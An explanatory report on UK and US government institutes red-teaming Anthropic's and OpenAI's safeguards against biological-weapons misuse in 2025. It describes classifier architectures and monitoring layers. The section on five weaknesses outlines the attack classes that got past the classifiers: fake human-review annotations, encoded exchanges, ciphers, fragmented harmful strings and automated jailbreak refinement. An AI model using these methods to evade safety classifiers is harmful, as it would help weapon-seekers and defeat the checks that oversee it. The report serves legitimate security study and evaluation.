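# UK AISI and US CAISI tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's misuse safeguards in 2025

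## The institutes, the agreements and the question they tested

In 2025 two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tried to break the safety measures of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies had consented. The testers mainly targeted misuse safeguards, which are measures meant to stop users from getting harmful help from a model, and concentrated on those against biological and other mass-casualty weapons. They got through repeatedly. CAISI also found a way to take control of a session of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and runs software on a user's behalf. Both companies described the work publicly on 12 September 2025 and reported changes to their defences.

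The institutes mostly tested a fairly narrow question, which was whether a skilled attacker could find one method that repeatedly gets dangerous answers out of a model. Both companies had chosen that question because of an assumption about how someone trying to make a weapon would use a chatbot, and that assumption is open to doubt.

### The two institutes

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London, criticised the change, telling Fortune (2025) that the government appeared to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority. Safeguards against weapons misuse are part of the security work the new name emphasises, so the change was probably neutral or helpful for this kind of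 testing. The institute employs specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to deliberately make models fail. It says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its work with companies is meant to help governments understand AI's risks better and make developers' systems more secure.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after a 2023 executive order, and took the name CAISI in June 2025. Its official purpose also changed. In 2024 NIST described the institute as a body for advancing "the science of AI safety". In *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), NIST wrote that President Trump had tasked the centre with helping American developers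 protect the private sector from AI security risks, including malicious hackers.

The American body is much smaller than the British one. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. By then the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it had no permanent leader and no current programme of published research. This was its state in late 2026, and it may have been in better shape when it did its 2025 work.

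### Voluntary agreements

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published on 29 August 2024, announced separate memoranda of understanding between the US institute and Anthropic and OpenAI. Each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. It also provided for joint research on how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in giving the companies feedback.

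The British agreements are less well documented publicly. Dataconomy (2024), a technology news site, briefly mentions that OpenAI had made a similar deal with the UK body in June 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a joint evaluation that the two institutes ran before o1's release on 5 December 2024.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) refers to "respective agreements" with the two bodies. Anthropic says the relationship began as consultations and grew into a partnership in which both teams had access to its systems at various stages of development. It says it wanted them involved because governments have expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling that helps them judge particular lines of attack.

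OpenAI's agreement with CAISI changed in 2025. In the GPT-5 system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI writes that it gave CAISI early access "under a newly signed, updated agreement" covering scientific collaboration and evaluations before and after deployment. It is unclear what the update changed, since the 2024 memorandum already covered joint research and access before and after release. The update may have extended the work to product security, which OpenAI and CAISI took up that July, but OpenAI does not link the two.

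None of these agreements lets either institute compel a company to submit a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the corresponding Anthropic post and UK AISI all use the word "voluntary". A company can therefore decline testing. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The newspaper's sources described concern inside the government and the institute. Neither side declared the relationship over, and UK AISI had tested the preceding model, but the institute missed the period when a developer can still change its safeguards before launch. The United States has not made testing compulsory either. CBS News (2026), in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, reported that the White House had finalized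 a voluntary testing framework that August but had not yet published it.

The companies could therefore have refused or stopped the 2025 tests. They deserve credit for going ahead, but because the tests were voluntary, the public record covers only systems the companies chose to hand over.

The main events of that year ran as follows.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 and for the first time activates AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections |
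| May | UK AISI starts attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse |
| July | CAISI and OpenAI begin joint work on the security of AI agents |
| 17 July | OpenAI publishes the system card for ChatGPT Agent, its first release with the safeguards it requires for "High capability" in biology and chemistry |
| August | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 7 August | OpenAI publishes the GPT-5 system card, which mentions the updated agreement with CAISI |
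| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a post about the tests |
| 25 September | NIST publishes a short notice that refers readers to the two posts |

High capability is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. In biology, it means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a severe threat. Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's defences before Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 came out, and continued afterwards. OpenAI describes UK AISI's work as a continuing collaboration not tied to any single launch. The launch dates are therefore a poor guide to when the testing happened. Much of what the testers broke was unfinished, so the counts of successful attacks include attacks on safeguards that were still in development.

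### The vocabulary, with a harmless example

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that can answer questions about every detective novel in its catalogue but must never reveal the murderer. Training the chatbot to decline requests for the murderer's name is called refusal training. A jailbreak is an input strategy that makes the model give the forbidden help anyway. For example, a reader might ask for a crossword about the book with the murderer's name as the last answer, and the chatbot might produce it.

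A universal jailbreak is one strategy that succeeds on most of the forbidden questions in a domain. The crossword trick would be one if it revealed the endings of nearly all the publisher's novels, rather than just one. A reader who found it could use it repeatedly and pass it on to people who would never have thought of it.

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, as an email filter separates spam from other mail. The publisher could place one between the chatbot and the reader to check every question and reply and block any that named a culprit. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers do roughly this for weapons-related content, and OpenAI combines a fast classifier with a slower reasoning model that it calls a monitor. With such a layer in place, an attacker has to fool the chatbot and also get past the filter.

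Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. The publisher would be red-teaming if it invited crime-fiction fans to try to extract the endings and report how they did it. A helpful-only model is a version without refusal training, so in the example it names the murderer when a reader asks. Developers use such versions to measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed, and as a baseline for evaluating jailbreaks. If the crossword gives the right name but the chatbot gets the motive and the weapon wrong, a comparison with the helpful-only answer shows how much the trick reduced the quality of the answer.

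In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic worries most about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which work across the questions in a domain and preserve the model's abilities, so that answers stay specific, detailed and correct. Anthropic treats both properties as matters of degree, since a strategy helps an attacker more if it is more universal or damages the answers less. OpenAI has a practical test instead of a formal definition. In the bug bounty described in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), outside researchers must climb a "ladder" of several steps with a single jailbreak strategy.

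A universal jailbreak can be much harder to find than an ordinary one. Anthropic ran a public challenge on an earlier version of its classifiers, in which participants had to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight.

### Why both companies aimed at reusable methods

A threat model describes who might attack, by what route and with what resources. Anthropic's covers people with a basic scientific education who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company expects the most serious projects to take weeks to months and non-experts to need "substantial and persistent guidance, involving dozens of queries." OpenAI took a similar view of biological threats. It worked with outside experts to map the stages through which someone might turn a known respiratory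 virus into a weapon, and concluded that such a person would have to keep returning to the model over weeks or months.

If that is right, a single leaked answer does little harm, because an attacker who needs more answers must break the safeguards again for each one and risk a ban every time. A universal jailbreak removes this difficulty. OpenAI therefore calls preventing universal jailbreaks "the core area of focus for our work", and repeats the phrase in the GPT-5 card. Anthropic's bug bounty pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its real-time defences, with higher payments for more universal methods.

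The danger Anthropic ranked highest was that an attacker would use an ordinary internet search to find a highly effective universal jailbreak that was already public. Such jailbreaks existed for most AI models when the company wrote its report, and the ASL-3 standard was largely an attempt to end this. The company thought an attacker was less likely to discover a method alone, or buy one on a black market, before its own bounty hunters found it. It expected such a jailbreak to be publicly available on no more than 10–20% of days, and the model's answers to be at least somewhat worse when one was used.

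The two threat models agree closely, but both companies consulted the biosecurity organization SecureBio, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had consulted separate experts. Both threat models also rest more on judgement than on data. Anthropic writes that the possibility of AI helping individuals to obtain such weapons is "uncertain and not yet empirically established". OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

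The scope also differs, because OpenAI guards against a second kind of user, the expert who wants to create or modify a known biological threat. The assumption that users need prolonged help fits experts less well than novices, because an expert may be missing only a few pieces. OpenAI applies its estimate of weeks or months to both.

### The doubt about short exchanges

An attacker who needs to make dozens of queries doesn't have to spread them over months. At the upper end of Anthropic's own expectation, a public universal jailbreak would be available on six to twelve days of a sixty-day project. The lack of one on the other days is a serious obstacle for someone who gets stuck in the fifth week and needs advice immediately, but much less of one for someone who can ask everything in one sitting.

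Anthropic acknowledges that non-experts might quickly put together a plan that helps them a great deal, then carry it out over a longer period without any model. It says it has no confident view of how likely this is. It thinks a person with months to spend is far more likely to benefit from repeated advice, so it "provisionally excluded" short interactions from its main analysis. The classifiers should block dangerous short exchanges too, but Anthropic concedes that it is harder to be sure how much this reduces the risk.

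OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent reports mixed expert opinion. Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours with the agent and found that they could "stack" tasks more effectively than with earlier models, so that a single interaction could cover background knowledge, experimental design and practical assistance. As agents get better at this, the number of queries becomes a poorer measure of how much help someone has had. Seven other experts, who each used a helpful-only version for three to five hours, thought it might compress days of research into minutes. But they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. They thought the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice, which is close to what both companies assume.

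OpenAI also gave participants without a background in biology two one-hour quizzes on making biological agents. They took one quiz with search engines and other ordinary resources, and the other with ChatGPT Agent as well. On one topic, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it; on the other, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. The experiment could detect only a large effect, and there was none. Participants used a pre-release version of the ordinary product, so the result concerns what a novice can get in an hour without a ready-made jailbreak. Anthropic did test one jailbreak in an internal trial, and considers the result further evidence that even successful jailbreaks may make a model's answers significantly worse. It adds that it is often unclear whether the loss is large enough to matter.

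## Claude's constitutional classifiers and the weaknesses found in them

Claude's refusal training alone is weak protection against jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sent thousands of machine-written jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model blocked only 14% of them on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers switched on. Anthropic built its ASL-3 protections around such classifiers, and UK AISI and CAISI attacked successive versions of them.

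### From written rules to a blocked answer

The classifiers are based on what Anthropic calls a constitution, a list in plain English of what Claude may and may not help with. The chemical-weapons version permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids helping to purify restricted ones. It lists permitted uses to keep the classifiers from blocking harmless chemistry. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes three groups: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be legitimate but bear on the threats that concern Anthropic.

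Anthropic then has a helpful-only model write training questions for every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic has these examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. The helpful-only model also invents new attacks from descriptions of jailbreaking techniques. Contractors supply ordinary questions to reduce false alarms. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples quickly. The drawback is that the classifiers learn mostly from ways of disguising harmful content that a person or model has already thought of.

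The original design had two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads Claude's reply while Claude is still writing it, and after every token (a word or part of a word) it estimates whether the finished reply will be harmful. Sharma and colleagues trained it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(y,t_{1:T})=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

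Here $y$ is 1 if the complete reply of $T$ tokens is harmful and 0 if it is not, and $p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})$ is the classifier's estimate after the first $T'$ tokens. The sum penalises a bad estimate at every point in the reply, which trains the classifier to flag harmful replies early. The first term, with weight $\lambda$, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token and keeps training stable. In use, the system cuts the reply off as soon as the estimate passes a threshold, and it cannot undo this. Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually switched during training from scoring the latest estimate to scoring the highest estimate so far.

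An output classifier that never sees the prompt can miss a dangerous reply if the user has told the model to let an innocent word stand for a dangerous one. Sharma and colleagues anticipated this and trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code. The output classifier therefore depended on the input classifier to catch codes that made no sense without the prompt. The input classifier also accounted for most of the overall drop in successful attacks on a sample of attempts from Anthropic's first red-teaming programme, cutting the success rate from about 14% to 2%. The output classifier reduced it further to 0.5%.

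Anthropic does not expect the real-time classifiers to catch everything, so slower, more powerful classifiers review traffic afterwards. This offline monitoring cannot stop an answer, but it can show that a jailbreak is in use and how often. The bug bounty is meant to attract jailbreaks that people might otherwise keep or sell. Anthropic ran an early version through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes, with the new classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7, and moved it to Claude Opus 4 when that model launched. Outside contractors also watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

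Once Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations on it and train a new classifier on those. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from its first red-teaming programme, split by date into two halves. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it can take days. False alarms on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The test was fairly easy because both halves came from the same programme and probably contained many of the same tricks.

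Anthropic's response plan has two tiers. The company can often adjust the classifiers in 1 to 10 days if the rest of the system doesn't need to change. If an attack exposes a fundamental vulnerability, the company may need to develop new defence techniques or a new architecture, which takes weeks to months.

### What ASL-3 does not try to stop

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the ASL-3 deployment measures are not meant to address problems unrelated to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, defend against non-universal jailbreaks, or prevent people from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the formula of a well-known nerve agent. The measures may do some of this incidentally. Anthropic also exempts some customers from the classifiers when their legitimate work requires it, after vetting them manually.

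According to a footnote in Anthropic's report on activating ASL-3, the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, and the company was still considering whether to extend them to some of the other categories.

That footnote matters for a claim that spread soon after Opus 4 came out, that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had found a universal jailbreak in six hours. The attack concerned chemical weapons, which the strongest protections did not then cover, so the claim was misleading about how long those protections held. The testers acknowledged that they had missed the footnote. They later found a general method that did get past the biological filters, and put the effort at around 40 person-hours, which is still only about a week's work for one person. Anthropic patched it after they reported it. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*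 (2025) confirms in general terms that the organisation found critical vulnerabilities in Opus 4's misuse safeguards and worked with Anthropic to mitigate them, but gives no hours.

### What paid and public attackers managed

Anthropic had earlier paid outsiders to attack a prototype. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active. Each was offered up to $15,000 to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually cites the cautious end of that range, "over 3,000 hours".

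An automated grader scored each answer by counting how many of the details typical of a helpful-only model's answer it contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the helpful-only average. None of the 113 submitted reports passed on all ten questions, although nine reports passed on more than six. Under a stricter standard that required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, the best report passed on five questions.

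These are good results, but the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which is too much for a commercial product. The grader was also the easiest part to beat. Many of the most successful participants reworded the question until it was nearly harmless, or got the model to write at such length that it hit enough of the expected details. Such answers would probably help a weapon-maker much less than their scores imply, which counts in the system's favor, but participants who were gaming the grader were also putting less effort into beating the classifiers. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but a software fault had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply, so even a good classifier would have failed.

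Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version of the classifiers, which raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing power. They tested this version automatically and did not use the paid attackers again.

The defence did worse in the public challenge of February 2025, which four people completed. The challenge ran for a week, and nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, the 339 people who passed the first question together spent roughly 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. The four who finished needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average.

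Anthropic's accounts differ on how many universal jailbreaks the contest produced. The ASL-3 report cites all four finishers as evidence that universal jailbreaks take a lot of effort. The February post counts only one of the four as universal. A second was borderline, because its finder had to give the model parts of the answer to the last question and make substantial changes for some others. The remaining two did not meet the contest's criteria. The average of 50 hours therefore comes mostly from attacks that the judges did not accept as clearly universal. It roughly indicates how long a skilled person needed to get through eight questions by any means, and is a weaker measure of the effort needed to find one reusable method.

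The conditions favoured the attackers in some respects. They could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real weapon-maker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, a method that worked on most questions did not easily work on the rest. After answering seven of the eight questions, everyone needed at least three more hours for the last, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of grader feedback.

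Summed over the eight questions, the average passing jailbreak scored about 69% of the helpful-only model's score. On the second question the jailbreaks scored slightly higher than the helpful-only model, at 4.8 against 4.4, although Anthropic describes the helpful-only scores as consistently much higher. Participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score. Anthropic thinks this explains much of the gap, so the 69% understates what a more patient attacker could have achieved.

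Anthropic acknowledges that little of this evidence applies to the deployed product. The attackers faced earlier classifiers than the ones Anthropic deployed, which are smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they may be less robust. Some questions are also easier to jailbreak than others, and attackers will get better with practice. The public challenge was about chemical weapons, while the first classifiers on Opus 4 dealt only with biological ones.

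### Tests closer to launch

Anthropic relied heavily on automated tests for the version it was about to release. In one test, it replayed attacks that outside bounty hunters had used against an early version of the classifiers to extract at least half the detail in a helpful-only model's answer. The release candidate blocked 98.3% of these attacks, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. In a second test, Anthropic applied known jailbreak transformations to 25 harmful biology questions to produce 10,000 examples, and the release candidate blocked 99.7% of them.

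Block rates were lower on two public question sets. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of the items in WMDP, which tests knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, and 72.3% of those in the Virology Capabilities Test. Both sets exclude the most hazardous material, and Anthropic did not expect to block everything, so these rates are less alarming than they look. The classifiers blocked 100% of the prompts from an internal trial about planning an attack.

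The release candidate seems to have been at least as good as its predecessor at blocking old, recorded attacks, but these can't adapt when blocked, as a human attacker can. Participants in Anthropic's bounty program and other testers had found several working attacks on the new classifiers by launch, and the company wrote that it had effective remedies for all of them. It did not publish how many hours the testers' attempts took.

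For its internal trial of a single jailbreak, Anthropic recruited 24 people with a scientific or technical education but no experience in biology and asked them to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus, in up to 16 hours over two to three days. Eight had only internet search, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert red-teamer. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

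The trial is fairly strong evidence about this one jailbreak. It was large enough to detect the benefit of an unguarded model, and most of that benefit was missing when people had to use the jailbreak. The jailbreak group had an extra day because of technical trouble, which should have helped it, although the trouble may also have taken up working time. With eight people in a group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade the answers as much.

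### The five classes of weakness

Anthropic's September 2025 post gives five examples of what the government testers found, but it does not identify which institute found each one or explain why each attack worked. The explanations below are therefore partly inference from how the classifiers operate.

The testers found that they could get past early classifiers by adding false annotations, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the content. This is a form of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text lead a model to behave in ways its designer did not intend. Some annotations let the content through entirely. The defence assumes that a classifier will judge everything in an exchange, but the classifier is itself a language model and receives claims about the content in the same way as the content itself. It apparently accepted these claims as true instead of judging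 them.

A second finding was a universal jailbreak that encoded the harmful exchange so that Anthropic's standard detection missed it. If one of the two classifiers can't read a message, the design can still work as long as the other can read it or at least detects that someone is setting up a code. An encoding that fools both defeats the design, and if Anthropic retrained either classifier against one code, the attacker could invent another. This seems to be why Anthropic did more than patch this jailbreak.

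The testers also disguised requests with ciphers and swapped characters. Anthropic lists this separately from the encoded exchange, although the distinction is unclear. The classifiers' training examples already included known jailbreak styles, on the assumption that a classifier trained on enough disguises would recognise new ones. A plausible reason this fails is that the classifiers are smaller than the model they guard, so Claude may be able to decode text that they cannot. Anthropic says its improved detection can now recognise disguised harmful content "regardless of encoding method". That is a very strong claim for a defence that learns from examples, and the post includes no test results to support it.

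Other universal jailbreaks split harmful strings into pieces and scattered them through a longer, innocent-looking text. The defences relied on a harmful request looking harmful somewhere in the text, so they missed the separate pieces, which the model then put back together. The testers had tailored these methods to Anthropic's defences, so a casual user would have been much less likely to find them.

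The fifth example is a system that the testers built to improve attacks automatically. They gave it a jailbreak that did not work very well, and it produced an effective universal one. Anthropic's case for its safeguards relies on the skilled human labour that a universal jailbreak needs. Anthropic calculated, for example, that someone who needed 50 hours to earn its top bounty of $26,000 would make about $520 an hour. If software does the refining, hours of human labour are no longer a good measure of an attack's cost. Dismissing a weak jailbreak also becomes riskier, since the system started from one. The testers had far more information than an ordinary attacker would, including the classifiers' scores, which probably made automation easier.

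| Weakness | Assumption it broke | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|
| False claims of human review | The classifier judges the text and does not take its word | Patched the vulnerabilities |
| Universal jailbreak that encoded the exchange | At least one classifier can read the exchange or notice the code | Restructured the safeguard architecture |
| Ciphers and character substitution | Training on many disguises prepares a classifier for new ones | Improved its detection systems |
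| Harmful strings split into fragments | A harmful request looks harmful in some single place | Made targeted improvements to its filters |
| Automated refinement of attacks | A universal jailbreak costs many hours of skilled human work | Is using the result to improve the safeguards |

The first remedy is the only one that Anthropic plainly says closed the vulnerability. It fits the faster tier of the response plan, which covers changes that take 1 to 10 days. The restructuring belongs in the slower tier. The remedies for ciphers and fragments could belong in either tier, depending on whether Anthropic retrained its existing classifiers or replaced them. Anthropic claims no fix for automated refinement, which is reasonable because the testers had produced the jailbreak only recently. It gives no dates for the findings or repairs, so outsiders cannot check whether it kept to its timetable.

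Some of these weaknesses were already known by September. Ciphers, innocuous substitutes for harmful keywords and prompt injection had been among the most successful strategies in the public challenge seven months earlier. The government testers may have found them independently, since Anthropic was already thanking UK AISI in February for attacking other prototypes. The attacks built around Anthropic's specific defences and the use of automation are more notable, because neither is among the strategies that Anthropic listed after the challenge.

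### The redesign and its causes

In January 2026, Anthropic described a new architecture in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from two kinds of attack that got past the older design. In reconstruction attacks, attackers scatter a harmful request through a harmless context and have the model reassemble it. In output obfuscation attacks, they have the model disguise its reply, sometimes so that nobody could interpret it without the prompt. Both exploit the older design's use of separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply.

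The main change is to let one classifier see both the prompt and the reply. This "exchange classifier" first checks the prompt, then checks the reply against it in batches of tokens as Claude writes. If the prompt has renamed a dangerous substance, the classifier may recognise it under its new name. It needed about 50% more computing power than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues next added a less demanding classifier that screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. A false alarm at the first stage now uses some extra computing time but does not cause a refusal.

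In the final version the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works from the numbers Claude computes internally while it reads and writes. At each token it takes a weighted sum of those internal activations. Training averages the results over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word does not set off the alarm. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines its score with that of a separate language-model classifier:

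$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes. The probe requires almost no extra computing, since Claude computes the activations anyway. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computing for the whole system at roughly 1% of what running Claude Opus 4 requires.

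Cunningham and colleagues had human red-teamers attack each version with eight questions. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Production traffic refused |
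|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are large and clear. The gain in robustness is likely but harder to measure, because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the old pair, about four vulnerabilities would have been expected in 226,000 queries, and two or fewer would turn up by chance about one time in five. For the final system, the equivalent chance is about one in eight. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities, where 18 or 19 would be expected at the old rate, and that difference is unlikely to be luck. These calculations treat queries as independent,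 which they aren't quite. The comparison is also imperfect because Anthropic changed half the questions and the payment scheme for the last two systems, and the older pair guarded a different Claude model.

Cunningham and colleagues attribute the discovery of the weaknesses to "our additional testing". They mention UK AISI and CAISI only in the acknowledgements, where they thank both, along with FAR.AI, for red-teaming various versions of the system. They do not say whether these changes are the restructuring that Anthropic credited to the government testers in September.

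The government findings probably contributed to the redesign. The reconstruction attacks closely resemble the fragmented strings in the September post, and an exchange classifier is a natural response to a jailbreak that encodes both sides of a conversation. If the restructuring corresponds to one part of the 2026 design, the exchange classifier is the best candidate, since Anthropic was still testing the final version on live traffic in December 2025. But Anthropic had other reasons for the change. The public challenge had already exposed the problem with codes and substituted words, and the old system was expensive to run. Anthropic also had some incentive to be generous with credit when thanking its government partners. The September post is therefore good evidence that the testers' jailbreak influenced the redesign, but only weak evidence that the redesign would not have happened without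 it.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether a successful jailbreak makes the model's answers worse. They ran Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, while applying two attacks that fragment the request and disguise the reply. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the first attack left little of the model's ability intact, while the second left a good deal more. They take this difference as a sign that attackers could probably develop methods that preserve still more. The government testers' automated system had done roughly that when it turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective one.

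In about 1,700 hours of attempts, bounty participants found no universal jailbreak of the final system, meaning one that got answers to all eight questions in at least half the usual detail. They found none for the two-stage cascade either, but according to a footnote to that result, unnamed expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty results can therefore miss jailbreaks that better-equipped attackers would find, including in the final system. However, by July 2026 FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reported no universal jailbreak of the newer Claude Fable 5 below an estimated cost of $14,000.

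## OpenAI's biological safeguards and the universal jailbreaks against them

OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse are broadly similar to Anthropic's. The main difference is that OpenAI's last real-time check is a reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought about a piece of content before classifying it. UK AISI found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and later found a jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards.

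### Why OpenAI treated both products as High capability

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI promises not to release a model with High capability until it is confident that it has reduced the risks enough. It had judged that o3, a reasoning model it released in April 2025, was below that level. Three months later it treated ChatGPT Agent, from the same family, as High, although the two were fairly close in ability. Eight people from SecureBio tried a helpful-only version of the agent and found it about as capable as o3, except on tasks that involve finding and comparing many sources. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent got four right and o3 averaged 1.5.

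OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could push a model past it even if none looked important alone. The company therefore decided not to wait for proof that a model had crossed the threshold.

For GPT-5, OpenAI instead applied the safeguards mainly to prepare the organisation for stronger versions. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes gpt-5-thinking, GPT-5's main reasoning model, as still on the cusp of High capability. SecureBio found its helpful-only version broadly similar to o3's.

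The High label is therefore poor evidence that either product was much more dangerous than o3. It could also mean that OpenAI had been too relaxed about o3. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an independent review of the system card, argues that OpenAI never ruled out dangerous capabilities in its earlier models. o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI had not explained why a model with that score would not meaningfully help a novice.

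The label changed OpenAI's safety argument. For earlier models, the company could argue that they lacked dangerous abilities. For ChatGPT Agent, as AI Lab Watch points out, it argued for the first time that a product was safe because its safeguards worked. Fortune (2025) quoted one defender of the decision who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive protections. Because OpenAI's argument for releasing the agent depends on its safeguards, a universal jailbreak directly weakens that argument.

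### The layers in order

OpenAI's safeguards start from a taxonomy of biological content with three main categories:

- **Biological weaponization** is help that has hardly any legitimate use, such as making an attack more effective.
- **High-risk dual-use biology** is any help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying an agent that can reproduce itself. Vaccine researchers need much of the same help.
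- **Low-risk dual-use biology** is general explanation that would not by itself enable anyone to run an experiment or obtain materials.

In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, an article for the non-profit NTI, Teran compares the categories to red, yellow and green traffic lights. The yellow category causes most of the difficulty because the same answer can help both a vaccine developer and a weapon-maker, and OpenAI usually can't tell which is asking.

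OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, though it can still answer dual-use questions in general terms. For GPT-5, the company added a method called safe-completions, which trains the model to consider whether its answer would be safe instead of whether the user seems to mean harm. OpenAI had found that training a model only to comply or refuse was brittle when users hid their intentions. A general enough answer is safe no matter who receives it, so safety depends less on guessing the user's motives.

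Whether GPT-5 refuses depends heavily on the form of the question. SecureBio found that, with its safeguards on, the model refused every prompt in a set of long practical tasks. It refused few or none of the questions in SecureBio's fixed sets, one of which covers hands-on work with dangerous human pathogens.

Outside the model, OpenAI runs two automatic checks in real time. A fast classifier checks only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, the monitor, the slower reasoning model, determines where a reply falls in the taxonomy and whether the user may see it. This presumably saves a lot of computing, because most conversations have nothing to do with biology. But anything the classifier fails to recognise as biology never reaches the monitor. The checks cover the user's messages, calls to outside tools and the final reply, so there may be several chances to catch disallowed content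 in a single exchange.

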